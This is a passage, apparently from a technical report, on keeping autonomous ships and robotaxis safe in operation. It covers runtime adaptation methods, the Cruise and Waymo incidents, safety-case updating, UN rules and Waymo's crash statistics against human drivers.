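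P(failure within *k* steps from *s*) = sum over all next states *t* of P(*s* → *t*) × P(failure within *k* − 1 steps from *t*)

A state that is already a failure has a failure probability of 1. A collision within one step is possible only from a close encounter, where the probability is 20 percent. From crossing traffic, the probability of a collision within two steps is 10 percent of 20 percent, or 2 percent. Within three steps, it is 0.4 × 2 percent plus 0.1 × 20 percent, or 2.8 percent. Moving to open water adds no term because a ship there can't collide in the remaining two steps.

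Suppose a ship must keep the probability of a collision within three steps below 2.5 percent, and crossing traffic raises it 0.3 percentage points above that limit. Vázquez and colleagues call this excess the criticality score and use it to rank situations. Before the ship sails, engineers revise its controllers until every situation has a score of zero.

At sea, SAVE runs the loop as follows:

1. It monitors which situation the ship is in and whether any of the listed failures has occurred.
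2. It updates the transition probabilities with the new data and checks the requirements from the current situation. If the ship meets them all, nothing changes.
3. If the ship violates one, SAVE scores every situation and blocks the worst. In the model, it removes all the ways out of that situation, so the ship stays there and goes no further.
4. It recalculates the scores and blocks the next worst situation, until no violations remain or it reaches a set maximum.
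5. The ship carries out the revised controller.

Blocking the close encounter in the invented chain reduces the collision probability to zero. On the real ship, blocking a situation means making a crash stop (an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision) whenever the ship enters it. The new controller is therefore mostly the old one plus a list of situations in which it must stop the ship.

### What the guarantee covers

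Vázquez and colleagues randomly disturbed the transition probabilities to represent changes such as faster vessels, then tested SAVE on 20 variants in which the ship's unadapted controller violated at least one requirement. SAVE, which could block up to four situations, found a controller with no violations in 14 of the 20 variants.

The requirements were very loose. Over the next 50 situations, the probability of having too little time to react had to stay below 99 percent, and the probability of a near-catastrophic collision had to stay below 95 percent. A ship with a 5.8 percent chance of such a collision in each situation would just meet the collision requirement. These limits are acceptable for demonstrating an algorithm, but meeting them doesn't make a controller safe in any ordinary sense.

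All six failures had criticality scores above 0.04 on the collision requirement, and the researchers suggest that engineers could use this when redesigning the controller. But SAVE also succeeded in at least three variants with scores above 0.04, close to the maximum of 0.05, which would mean certain failure. Engineers evidently can't tell from the score alone which situations SAVE can repair. The study also doesn't measure how often the adapted ship would stop, so a controller that rarely finished a voyage could still pass.

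A bigger weakness is that the model assumes stopping works. It has no transitions out of a blocked situation, so a blocked situation can't lead to a collision. In the invented chain, a ship in crossing traffic has a 16 percent chance of reaching a close encounter within three steps. If one crash stop in ten ended in a collision, the true collision risk would be about 1.6 percent, but the model would give zero. Large ships can take a kilometre or more to stop, and Vázquez and colleagues leave implementing the manoeuvre and running a full simulation to future work.

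The model's estimates may also lag behind a change in conditions. Suppose tests recorded 1,000 moves by crossing traffic, and 100 of them led to a close encounter. Conditions then change, and 8 of the next 20 moves lead to one. Pooling all the data raises the estimate from 10 percent to only 10.6 percent, although the recent rate is 40 percent. Giving the old data less weight would make the ship react sooner to real changes, but it would also react more often to chance variation.

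The calculation took seconds, which suits a ship much better than a car. In the test by Vázquez and colleagues, every situation leads to every other, so the number of transitions grows with the square of the number of situations, not exponentially as they write. Ten times as many situations need about 100 times as many transitions. They rightly call this the worst case, since many real situations never follow each other directly. A finely divided domain, like the one for CUBICS, is a bigger obstacle. Its 65,536 situations could have up to 4.3 billion transitions, and SAVE would have to repeat its scoring after each situation it blocked.

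SAVE can respond to a condition that nobody listed if the condition changes how often the listed situations follow one another. This is an advantage over fixed thresholds. SAVE still needs sensors that identify the current situation correctly and a way to stop that leaves the ship safe.

### Pulling over with a person under the car

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. After a perception error, it then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h) while pulling over.

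The investigation that Cruise commissioned found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The software usually responded to a minor collision by moving the car out of traffic. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars, telling NHTSA that its collision detection software could make a car pull over when it should stay still. California had already suspended the company's permits for driverless operation.

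The car's manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition itself caused harm. Designers can compare the available ways of stopping by averaging the harm each would cause across the possible situations, as in dynamic risk assessment.

Suppose a car that stays in its lane after a crash has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing another serious injury, because someone may drive into it. If a person is underneath the car, pulling over will almost certainly injure them seriously. Pulling over is then safer only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about 1 in 1,000. A car that has just hit a pedestrian and can no longer detect her can't justify an estimate anywhere near that low.

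The fallback must therefore store what was in front of the car before the impact, much as the Uber test car in Tempe needed the earlier positions of the woman it was tracking. It also has to work without help, because at the reported speed the car probably covered those 6 metres in less than five seconds, too little time for a remote worker to understand the scene and intervene.

### The December 2025 blackout

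On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, according to Waymo's filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, though, a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for an answer.

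The first hours went fairly well. In testimony reported by The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told city supervisors that as the blackout continued into the evening, the cars encountered more dark junctions and sent more requests, until the requests overloaded the staff. Cars stood still in traffic, sometimes in junctions. Waymo then paused its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

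Remote assistance is efficient because cars usually need help at different times. Suppose 800 cars each ask one question every four hours, and each answer takes two minutes. On average, about seven staff are busy, and 15 will almost always be enough. Suppose that in a blackout each moving car asks a question every ten minutes. Keeping all 800 moving would take 160 staff. With only 15, the queue grows until 725 cars are standing still and the remaining 75 ask questions only as fast as the staff can answer them.

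These figures are invented, but they show why recruiting a few more people would not have helped much. Waymo instead reduced the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when the fleet was small, and after the blackout it changed the software so that the company can alert every car to a regional power cut. Its director of product management said that in such an outage, cars that meet dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). In the example, if each car sent a request only once every 200 minutes, the same 15 people would usually cope.

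The change removes a human check in the conditions Waymo created the check for. That is probably reasonable, given the thousands of dark junctions the cars had crossed, but it depends on how often staff used to tell cars to wait. The change also deals only with power cuts. A time limit would be a more general remedy. A car that got no answer within, say, 30 seconds would move out of the way if it could do so safely, instead of continuing to wait as the cars in the filing did.

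Waymo told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In its own filing, San Francisco counted three events in which autonomous vehicles directly affected the fire department's response, but said its records could not give a complete picture. The San Francisco Chronicle put the number of stalled Waymo cars at 1,600, nearly twice the 829 cars Waymo says it has in the area. The higher figure may count stops rather than cars, since one car can stall several times.

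Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure "entirely foreseeable", Smart Cities Dive reported. He has a strong case. A dark traffic light was a known scenario, and the software handled it, but the company had apparently not prepared well enough for hundreds of cars meeting dark lights on the same evening. That scenario involves the whole fleet and its staff, so it doesn't show up when engineers test one car at a time.

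### What remote staff can and cannot supply

Remote staff are good at interpreting scenes, and can often tell from a camera image that a police officer is waving the car through or that the cones ahead are left over from yesterday. Waymo's remote workers advise the car on the safest action rather than taking control, and the car typically follows that advice, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). This works better over a slow connection than remote steering would, because the car still brakes and avoids obstacles by itself. It also means that the worker can't move a car if its own software keeps it stopped.

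Remote staff see only what the car's sensors send them. If spray covers the cameras, they get the same poor image as the software, though they probably have a better idea of what it might be hiding. They also depend on a mobile network that a power cut or a storm may damage. At a hearing in March 2026, a city supervisor questioned Waymo's reliance on operators in the Philippines. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), the company replied that the operators' location had made no difference in the blackout and that it can add staff to match demand. Distance probably matters less than capacity, but adding staff takes time, and a blackout can double the number of requests within minutes.

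Other people need support at the same time as the cars. During the blackout, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency personnel were on hold for 53 minutes at least once, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A separate team with its own phone lines would make the hotline less vulnerable to a surge in questions from cars.

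Remote staff cannot physically push a stopped car out of a junction. Police officers and firefighters have sometimes had to move the cars, and the city and Waymo agree that the company relies on them too much, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. An operator therefore needs its own crews near the cars, and enough of them for days when traffic is barely moving. After the blackout, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued that regulators should set rules for how companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). When Waymo applied for new permissions in 2026, the state commission asked it for more information on how it keeps riders safe during disruptions (CPUC, 2026).

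### The flood of November 18, 2026

Waymo had more warning of the next emergency. Company officials said they had tracked the storm for hours and scaled back operations before stopping them (Focal News, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets*, 2026). Cars still got stuck. At about 10:20 a.m., one stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). The app told riders that the service had paused shortly after 11.

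Stopping in front of deep water can be sensible for a single car but still put other drivers at risk. *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a San Francisco Chronicle report that other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get around a stopped Waymo car. A fallback based only on the risk to the car and its passengers will miss this harm. The passengers themselves are safe only as long as the water stays low, so the car has to keep checking whether the place where it stopped is still safe.

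Scaling back a fleet puts fewer cars at risk but does not make any of them better at handling a flood. If each car has a 1 percent chance of getting stuck, about eight cars in a fleet of 800 will get stuck, compared with two in a fleet of 200. A smaller fleet also leaves more remote staff for each car, but apparently there were not enough that morning. One rider said his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and he could no longer connect to support. Another spoke to three specialists in turn, who took half an hour to get her car into the right-hand lane. After the blackout, Waymo had changed how its cars respond to dark traffic lights, but eleven months later a different cause produced a similar shortage of help.

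The first rider posted his complaint at about 10:20, so his trip must have begun before 9 a.m., some two hours before the pause. A car that pulls over repeatedly on one trip is strong evidence that conditions exceed what the fleet can handle. An automatic rule could have closed the flooded districts after the first few such trips, although Waymo would still have had to move the cars already there to higher ground.

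Five days later the company acted earlier, pausing its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on November 23 and citing forecasts of severe storms and exceptionally high tides (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, so the pause probably inconvenienced relatively few riders. An earthquake would come without such warning, and cars already on the road would have to find safe places to stop on their own, perhaps with the traffic lights and the phone network both out.

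## Keeping the safety argument current

When Waymo dropped the human check at dark traffic lights during regional power cuts, any part of its safety argument that relied on that check became outdated. A new road layout or type of cone can also make parts of the argument outdated, even if the software hasn't changed.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers divide a broad claim, such as "the robotaxi drives safely near roadworks", into narrower ones, such as "the car detects cones" and "the car stays out of the lane they close". The evidence that the car detects cones might be a test in which the camera network found 96 percent of them.

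*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) takes its criteria for a valid argument from UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles, which requires that evidence support every claim and that the evidence itself be sound. The cone test supports its claim only as long as the cones on the road look like those in the test images, but the document does not change when they no longer do.

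### Practical drift

A company can also use up its safety margin gradually while operations still look normal. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, call this practical drift and propose a way to measure it in aviation. It often starts with a reasonable compromise, such as relaxing a precaution to save time. Nothing bad happens, so staff later relax it a little more. Denney and Pai compare this to drivers keeping up with traffic moving faster than the speed limit, which isn't always unsafe but generally raises the risk.

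Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along the runway centreline while taxiing, using a neural network that estimates its position from camera images. The accident to avoid is running off the side of the runway. One barrier against it disengages the network when its position estimates become unreliable, and another is emergency braking. Suppose operators want aircraft to clear the runway sooner, so they let the aircraft stray further before the network disengages. The method then works as follows:

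1. Before deployment, engineers estimate the barrier's reliability. It worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75 percent.
2. In operation, they keep counting failures against the original requirement, because counting against the relaxed one would hide the change. They find four failures in ten taxi operations.
3. They combine the two sets of results, which gives (24 + 6) / (32 + 10), or 71 percent.
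4. They put this figure into a risk model, along with a new estimate of how often something obscures the runway markings, and calculate:

risk ratio = current probability of the accident / probability in the approved safety case

The probability of running off the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, a risk ratio of 1.49. The usual table of risk levels shows no change because both figures fall in the same broad band. If operators then also delay the emergency braking, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the approved level and violates the safety target even if no aircraft has left a runway.

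Denney and Pai made up these numbers to illustrate the method and have no field data. Ten operations also reveal little about whether a barrier has changed. If the barrier still failed in 25 percent of operations, as in the tests, it would have about a 22 percent chance of failing at least four times in ten operations. Denney and Pai suggest a limit of two failures in ten operations, and the same unchanged barrier would have a 47 percent chance of exceeding it.

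The six successes are also doubtful. To update the risk model, Denney and Pai assume that something obscured the markings in only the four operations where the barrier failed. If so, the aircraft didn't need the barrier in the other six, and those operations are not evidence that it works. Without them, its estimated reliability is 24 out of 36, or 67 percent.

Denney and Pai warn that systems may cause this kind of drift if they trade safety against performance from moment to moment instead of always assuming the worst case. Trapp's proposal to relax requirements when a car can rule out certain situations seems open to the same objection, so an operator who adopts it would have an extra reason to track the risk ratio over months.

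### How a missed cone weakens a claim

A safety performance indicator is a quantity measured during operation to check whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it is evidence against that claim. The first row of this table comes from Herd and Heinemann, and the other two are invented.

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects traffic cones. | Share of nearby cones missed in an image | Half |
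| The car keeps clear of pedestrians. | Passes closer than 2 metres, per 10,000 kilometres | 1 |
| Remote staff answer in time. | Share of requests that wait more than 30 seconds | 1 in 1,000 |

Linking a measurement to a claim lets engineers see which part of the safety case a bad result puts in doubt. If remote staff start answering late, any part that relies on their help is in doubt, but the claim about cones is unaffected.

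Herd and Heinemann calculate how far an observation should change confidence in a claim. They use subjective logic, the method behind CUBICS, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty according to the number of successes and failures. Their cone detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in tests, which gives a belief of 0.956 and almost no uncertainty. They then add some uncertainty by hand, because the test images may not be good enough. During operation, the software repeats four steps:

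1. It takes ten images and counts each one as a failure if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance, and otherwise as a success.
2. It turns the ten results into an opinion about the indicator.
3. It adds this evidence to the evidence for the claim.
4. If there were failures, it also moves some of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator.

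Suppose the claim starts with evidence worth 36 successes and 2 failures, and the next ten images contain 3 failures. The disbelief in the indicator is 3/(7 + 3 + 2), or 0.25. If the penalty moves exactly that share of the belief, the claim changes like this:

| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ten images | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After adding the evidence | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
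| After the penalty | 0.645 | 0.315 | 0.04 |

An ordinary statistical update would stop at the second row. Herd and Heinemann add the penalty because a violation needs prompt action, while a spell without violations is only weak evidence of safety. Belief then recovers slowly, taking 13 sets of ten images without a failure to get back to 0.90 in this example.

As an odd side effect of the penalty, a better-tested claim takes longer to recover from one bad moment. If the claim had kept the full weight of its 2,440 test results, the same ten images would have cut belief in it from 0.96 to 0.72, and recovery would have taken about 1,300 clean sets.

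The new numbers are useful only if somebody acts on them. A fleet operator could decide, for example, that if disbelief stays above 0.3 for three sets in a row, its cars will avoid construction zones until engineers have looked at the images. Herd and Heinemann also suggest adding human oversight, or collecting and labelling new images to retrain the detector. They recommend waiting until a drop in confidence persists, so that the fleet doesn't keep switching back and forth. They also recommend recording every decision for auditors.

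Herd and Heinemann tested the calculation in the CARLA driving simulator. Belief fell when the detector missed several cones, probably because some were hidden, and then slowly recovered. In a short night-time drive, some uncertainty remained because there was too little evidence. These results show that the numbers move in the intended direction. They didn't test whether acting on the numbers would prevent collisions, or whether the penalty gives better warnings than a simple count of failures.

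The indicator has two weaknesses. An image with no cones counts as a success, so an hour on a highway without cones would increase confidence in cone detection. This is the same mistake as crediting the aircraft's barrier with operations that didn't need it. The threshold is also too loose for the claim. A detector that missed 40 percent of the cones in every image would never violate it, so confidence in a claim based on finding 96 percent of them would keep rising. Engineers could fix both weaknesses by counting only images that contain cones and choosing a stricter threshold.

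The simulator also provided the position of every cone. Without that information, a real car would have the same trouble counting missed cones as CUBICS has counting missed people.

### Which claims need new evidence

When belief in a claim falls, engineers still have to find out what else in the safety case depends on the same evidence. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) focuses on this problem. It cites a survey which found that companies mostly maintain safety cases by hand, at high cost and with many errors, and that estimates of what a change affects tend to be too pessimistic.

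The framework starts from formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a model of a system meets a specification. In the example, a robot patrols four points in a nuclear store. A safety controller slows it down when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. A program called a model checker explored all 209 states of the controller's model and confirmed that it can never get stuck. A second model checker calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone.

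Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote a tool that links the second model checker to the safety case. When an engineer saves a change to the list of required properties, the tool rechecks the model and rewrites the matching part of the argument. Engineers then add labels by hand to record which claims need monitoring in operation and how much work it would take to replace their evidence.

The rest of the framework is still a plan. A monitor would reopen a claim if confidence in it fell below a set level, such as 0.95. After an update, engineers would sort the reopened claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and replace evidence according to its cost and its importance for safety. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before deployment, and they have demonstrated it only on a model of the robot.

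The two approaches complement each other. Herd and Heinemann's calculation could supply the confidence level at which a claim is reopened, and the framework could then identify the proofs and tests that engineers have to repeat. Such proofs suit the robot's small controller much better than a cone detector, because the detector has no full specification to prove it against.

Automatic rewriting keeps the argument consistent with the formulas, but a formula may not express what the engineers meant. In the robot study, one property is described as guaranteeing that the robot always slows down when radiation is at warning level. The formula requires only that, at some point in the mission, radiation is at warning level while the robot is in its slow mode. A robot that slowed for one warning and ignored the next would still satisfy it. This gap is probably harmless, because a separate check on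 the other model covers the speed command after every radiation reading. In a larger safety case, though, the tool could reproduce such a mismatch after every change without anyone noticing.

### Learning from near misses

Crashes are a lagging indicator, since they reveal a problem only after it has caused harm. Dietterich recommends counting two leading indicators, near misses and anomalies such as objects the system doesn't recognise, because both can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone.

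Near misses can also be used to detect a change in risk sooner than crashes, because there are more of them. Suppose a fleet averages one serious crash and 120 near misses a year, and its risk then doubles. Two crashes in a year would be weak evidence of the change, since a fleet with unchanged risk has a 26 percent chance of at least two. But near misses would rise from about 10 a month to about 20, and a fleet with unchanged risk would have 20 or more in a given month less than half a percent of the time. This works only if near misses and crashes rise together.

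Engineers can detect many near misses by defining a safety margin around each known hazard and recording every time the car enters it. Very hard braking or steering can also indicate a near miss. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an index of vehicle regulation documents, the European Commission tested two such measures on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead did better than the time left before a collision, with an 88 percent chance of rating a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving.

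A measure with this score might flag 80 percent of crashes and 20 percent of normal driving. That false alarm rate is far too high for judging single events, but a fleet operator could still track whether the flagged share rises from month to month. The records come from human drivers, so the thresholds may need to change for a robotaxi with a shorter response time.

A safety margin misses some close calls, such as Dietterich's case of the pedestrian who jumps clear, which he calls a counterfactual near miss. To find one, software has to replay the event without the jump. If the car passed 2.4 metres from a pedestrian who had just jumped 1.5 metres to the side, the replay would give a distance of 0.9 metres, less than the required 2 metres.

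The replay is harder than the subtraction. It has to run the driving software, because the car might have braked if the pedestrian had stayed where she was. It also needs a model of what she would otherwise have done, because she may have moved only to step over a puddle. Dietterich says the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causality provides the mathematics, but he proposes the idea as a doctoral thesis topic and has no results yet.

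### Shadow mode and software updates

In shadow mode, new software receives live sensor data and computes what it would do, while the old software keeps driving the car. The car records where the two disagree. Trapp suggests using shadow mode to prepare the safety case for the next release. Engineers first work out which evidence that safety case lacks, and the current fleet then collects it. If the new release needs evidence about cones at night, the cars can save only the night-time scenes with cones.

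Shadow mode is good at testing perception. If the new software detects a closed lane at 80 metres and the old software at 40, the recording shows the difference with no risk to anyone. It provides much weaker evidence about driving decisions. If the new software would have moved into a gap that the old software left alone, the recording can't show how the driver behind would have reacted, and a second later the new software is receiving data from a position it would not have driven to. Shadow mode also doesn't test whether the new software can recover from problems it causes.

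Once the new software takes control, the evidence from driving with the old version no longer fully applies. Trapp gives a cycle time of 10 to 14 days for the car industry. In 14 days, 1,000 cars each driving ten hours a day log 140,000 hours. If nobody dies in that time, a company can be 95 percent confident that the software causes less than one death in about 47,000 hours. Dietterich gives one death in 100 million hours as an example of an acceptable risk for a truck on a freeway. To demonstrate that level of safety by driving alone, this fleet would need more than 80 years without a death or a software change.

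Companies therefore have to reuse old evidence, and it is hard to decide how much of it still applies. A change to the passenger app shouldn't affect the evidence about braking. But if engineers retrain a neural network on extra images of cones, its response to cyclists may change too, because the network uses the same internal numbers to process both. Running the old and new versions on the same recorded trips can reveal many such changes, but only in situations that those trips include.

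Herd and Heinemann suggest gradually increasing the uncertainty of a claim when no fresh evidence arrives, and engineers could similarly discount old evidence after an update. If they kept only a tenth of the weight of the 2,440 cone tests after retraining the network, the expected success rate would hardly change, but the uncertainty would rise from 0.0008 to 0.008, and new observations would count for about ten times as much. The method gives no basis for choosing a tenth. An update can also fail to fix the problem it targets, as Waymo's did for closed lanes, so the old failures should stay in the record until new evidence outweighs them.

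### Legal duties at the end of 2026

Some regulators now want companies to keep monitoring safety after a vehicle goes on sale. The main new rules come from the United Nations forum for vehicle regulation, which adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on June 24, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The forum adopted two versions with a shared technical basis because different groups of countries belong to two separate agreements.

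| Rules | Where they apply | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Countries in a 1958 agreement, including Japan, South Korea and EU members | Not yet in force |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | A template for countries in a 1998 agreement, including the US, China and Canada | Adopted, but has no force until a country writes it into its own law |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | European Union | In force |
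| US order on crash reporting | Manufacturers and operators named by NHTSA | Renewal of its approval requested |

Regulation No. 185 is the binding UN version. A United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30 gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends in late January 2027. That many objections seem unlikely, since the countries that voted in June were unanimous, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, so a weak safety case accepted by one authority could affect many countries.

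Both UN versions require a safety case showing the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles in service and report significant safety events to the authorities. Auditors must check the manufacturer's safety management throughout the system's life (UN News, 2026). Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on these measures than on tests with a pass mark, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An out-of-date safety case would therefore undermine the approval.

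Much of the detail is still undecided. Draft guidance lets each manufacturer explain how it determines what a careful human driver would achieve, and the forum expects to vote on it in March 2027. In September 2026 the UK pointed out that some requirements lack instructions for assessing them. The European Commission has already proposed changes to the sections on safety management and monitoring.

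The European Union can get some of this information before the UN regulation applies, because its existing rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use. China is preparing mandatory national standards that build on the global template and add more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

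In the United States, no federal safety rule specific to automated driving was in force as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires the companies it names to report certain crashes. The agency has asked to continue this reporting for three years with lighter requirements. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and monitoring after deployment, and is accepting comments until July 31, 2027. Crash reports cover only part of what a regulator needs to know. If a robotaxi drives into a closed lane and hits nothing, NHTSA would have to learn about it another way, such as from a recall filing or a passenger's video.

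## What robotaxi fleets have shown

Waymo is the only US robotaxi company that regularly publishes how far its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles this way in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On city streets, its cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But they have also driven into closed freeway lanes and past stopped school buses, and they continued to do both after Waymo changed the software to prevent it.

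### The crash record

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, and it excludes freeways.

| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious injury or death** | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99) |
| **Airbag deployed in any vehicle** | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85) |
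| **Any injury** | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85) |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98) |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58) |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97) |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94) |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92) |

The intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts alone, treating crashes as independent and the human figures as exact. This makes the intervals slightly too narrow, but chance still can't explain reductions this large.

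Rear-end crashes improved least and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Careful driving can keep a car from hitting the vehicle ahead, but it does much less to keep the car from being hit from behind.

### Which human drivers

The figures for human drivers come from police records. Waymo's researchers divided the number of passenger-vehicle crashes in the counties where its cars operate by the miles people drove there. They then made two adjustments that affect the result a good deal.

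Many crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so it multiplies the reported human injury rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.5. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably make human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

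Waymo also adjusts for location, because dense parts of a city have more crashes per mile. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. This makes a big difference in San Francisco, which accounts for more than half of the expected human injury crashes but less than a third of the miles.

The benchmark also includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or asleep. It is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries robotaxis prevent today. It can't show that a car meets the new UN rules' standard of driving as well as a competent and careful human, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

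### An independent comparison

Waymo publishes enough data for others to check its figures, but the company chose the method for calculating them. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund.

Companies have had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, while human drivers often don't report much more serious crashes. The three researchers therefore read the written account of every crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 percent of the 736 crashes. Their judgement is subjective, but they didn't have to guess how many human crashes go unreported.

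Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, again excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval from 60 to 75 percent.

The crash types help explain Waymo's own figures. In two-vehicle crashes, its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than they did human-driven ones, but the uncertainty interval runs from 65 percent less to 3 percent more, so Waymo may have had no advantage there. Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate in Austin and 19 percent higher for crashes with cyclists, but those results rest on only two and three crashes respectively. The larger record to June 2026 removes most of the doubt about cyclists.

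About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside, which lowers the injury rate even without better driving. But airbags deploy in empty cars too, as Waymo points out, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes did.

The two studies disagree most about San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found a 35 percent lower crash rate and Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. Most of this gap seems to come from the human benchmarks. In Phoenix, Waymo and IIHS both start from a human rate of 1.33 injury crashes per million miles, which Waymo raises to 1.95 to correct for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's uncorrected rate would be about 4.6, while the IIHS rate is 1.27.

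The IIHS study uses the whole urbanized area, which stretches well beyond the city, so the gap probably reflects a real difference between locations. Waymo's choice is fairer if its cars spend most of their time in the crowded centre. With the lower figure for San Francisco and the same correction for unreported crashes, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 71 percent.

### Why other companies are missing

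Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that without mileage nobody can tell how common a company's crashes are. For example, Cruise, which stopped driverless service in 2023, had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation, which could be good or bad depending on how far the cars drove.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. A language model sorted written crash reports from all operators into standard types. The study then compared the driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human-driver crashes. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of the driverless crashes than of the human-driver crashes, between about a fifth and a half as large depending on the definitions.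 Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a much smaller share.

The mix of crash types doesn't measure how often crashes happen, since a company with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. Waymo also accounts for 79 percent of the driverless crashes in the comparison, even under the broader definition of "driverless".

Rear-end crashes allow a slightly stronger conclusion, because each one has a striking vehicle and a struck one, and human drivers as a group are in each position equally often. Driverless cars struck another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. Without Waymo, the ratio was 14 to 100, though the interval ran from zero to 45, so other companies' cars also seem to be good at avoiding the car ahead. Sudden braking by driverless cars could produce the same ratio by causing more vehicles to hit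 them, but Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

Raw crash reports can be badly misleading because operators tow even lightly damaged driverless cars if they can't resume driving by themselves. When Jang counted any towed vehicle as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes appeared to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes were left.

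### Why deaths need more miles

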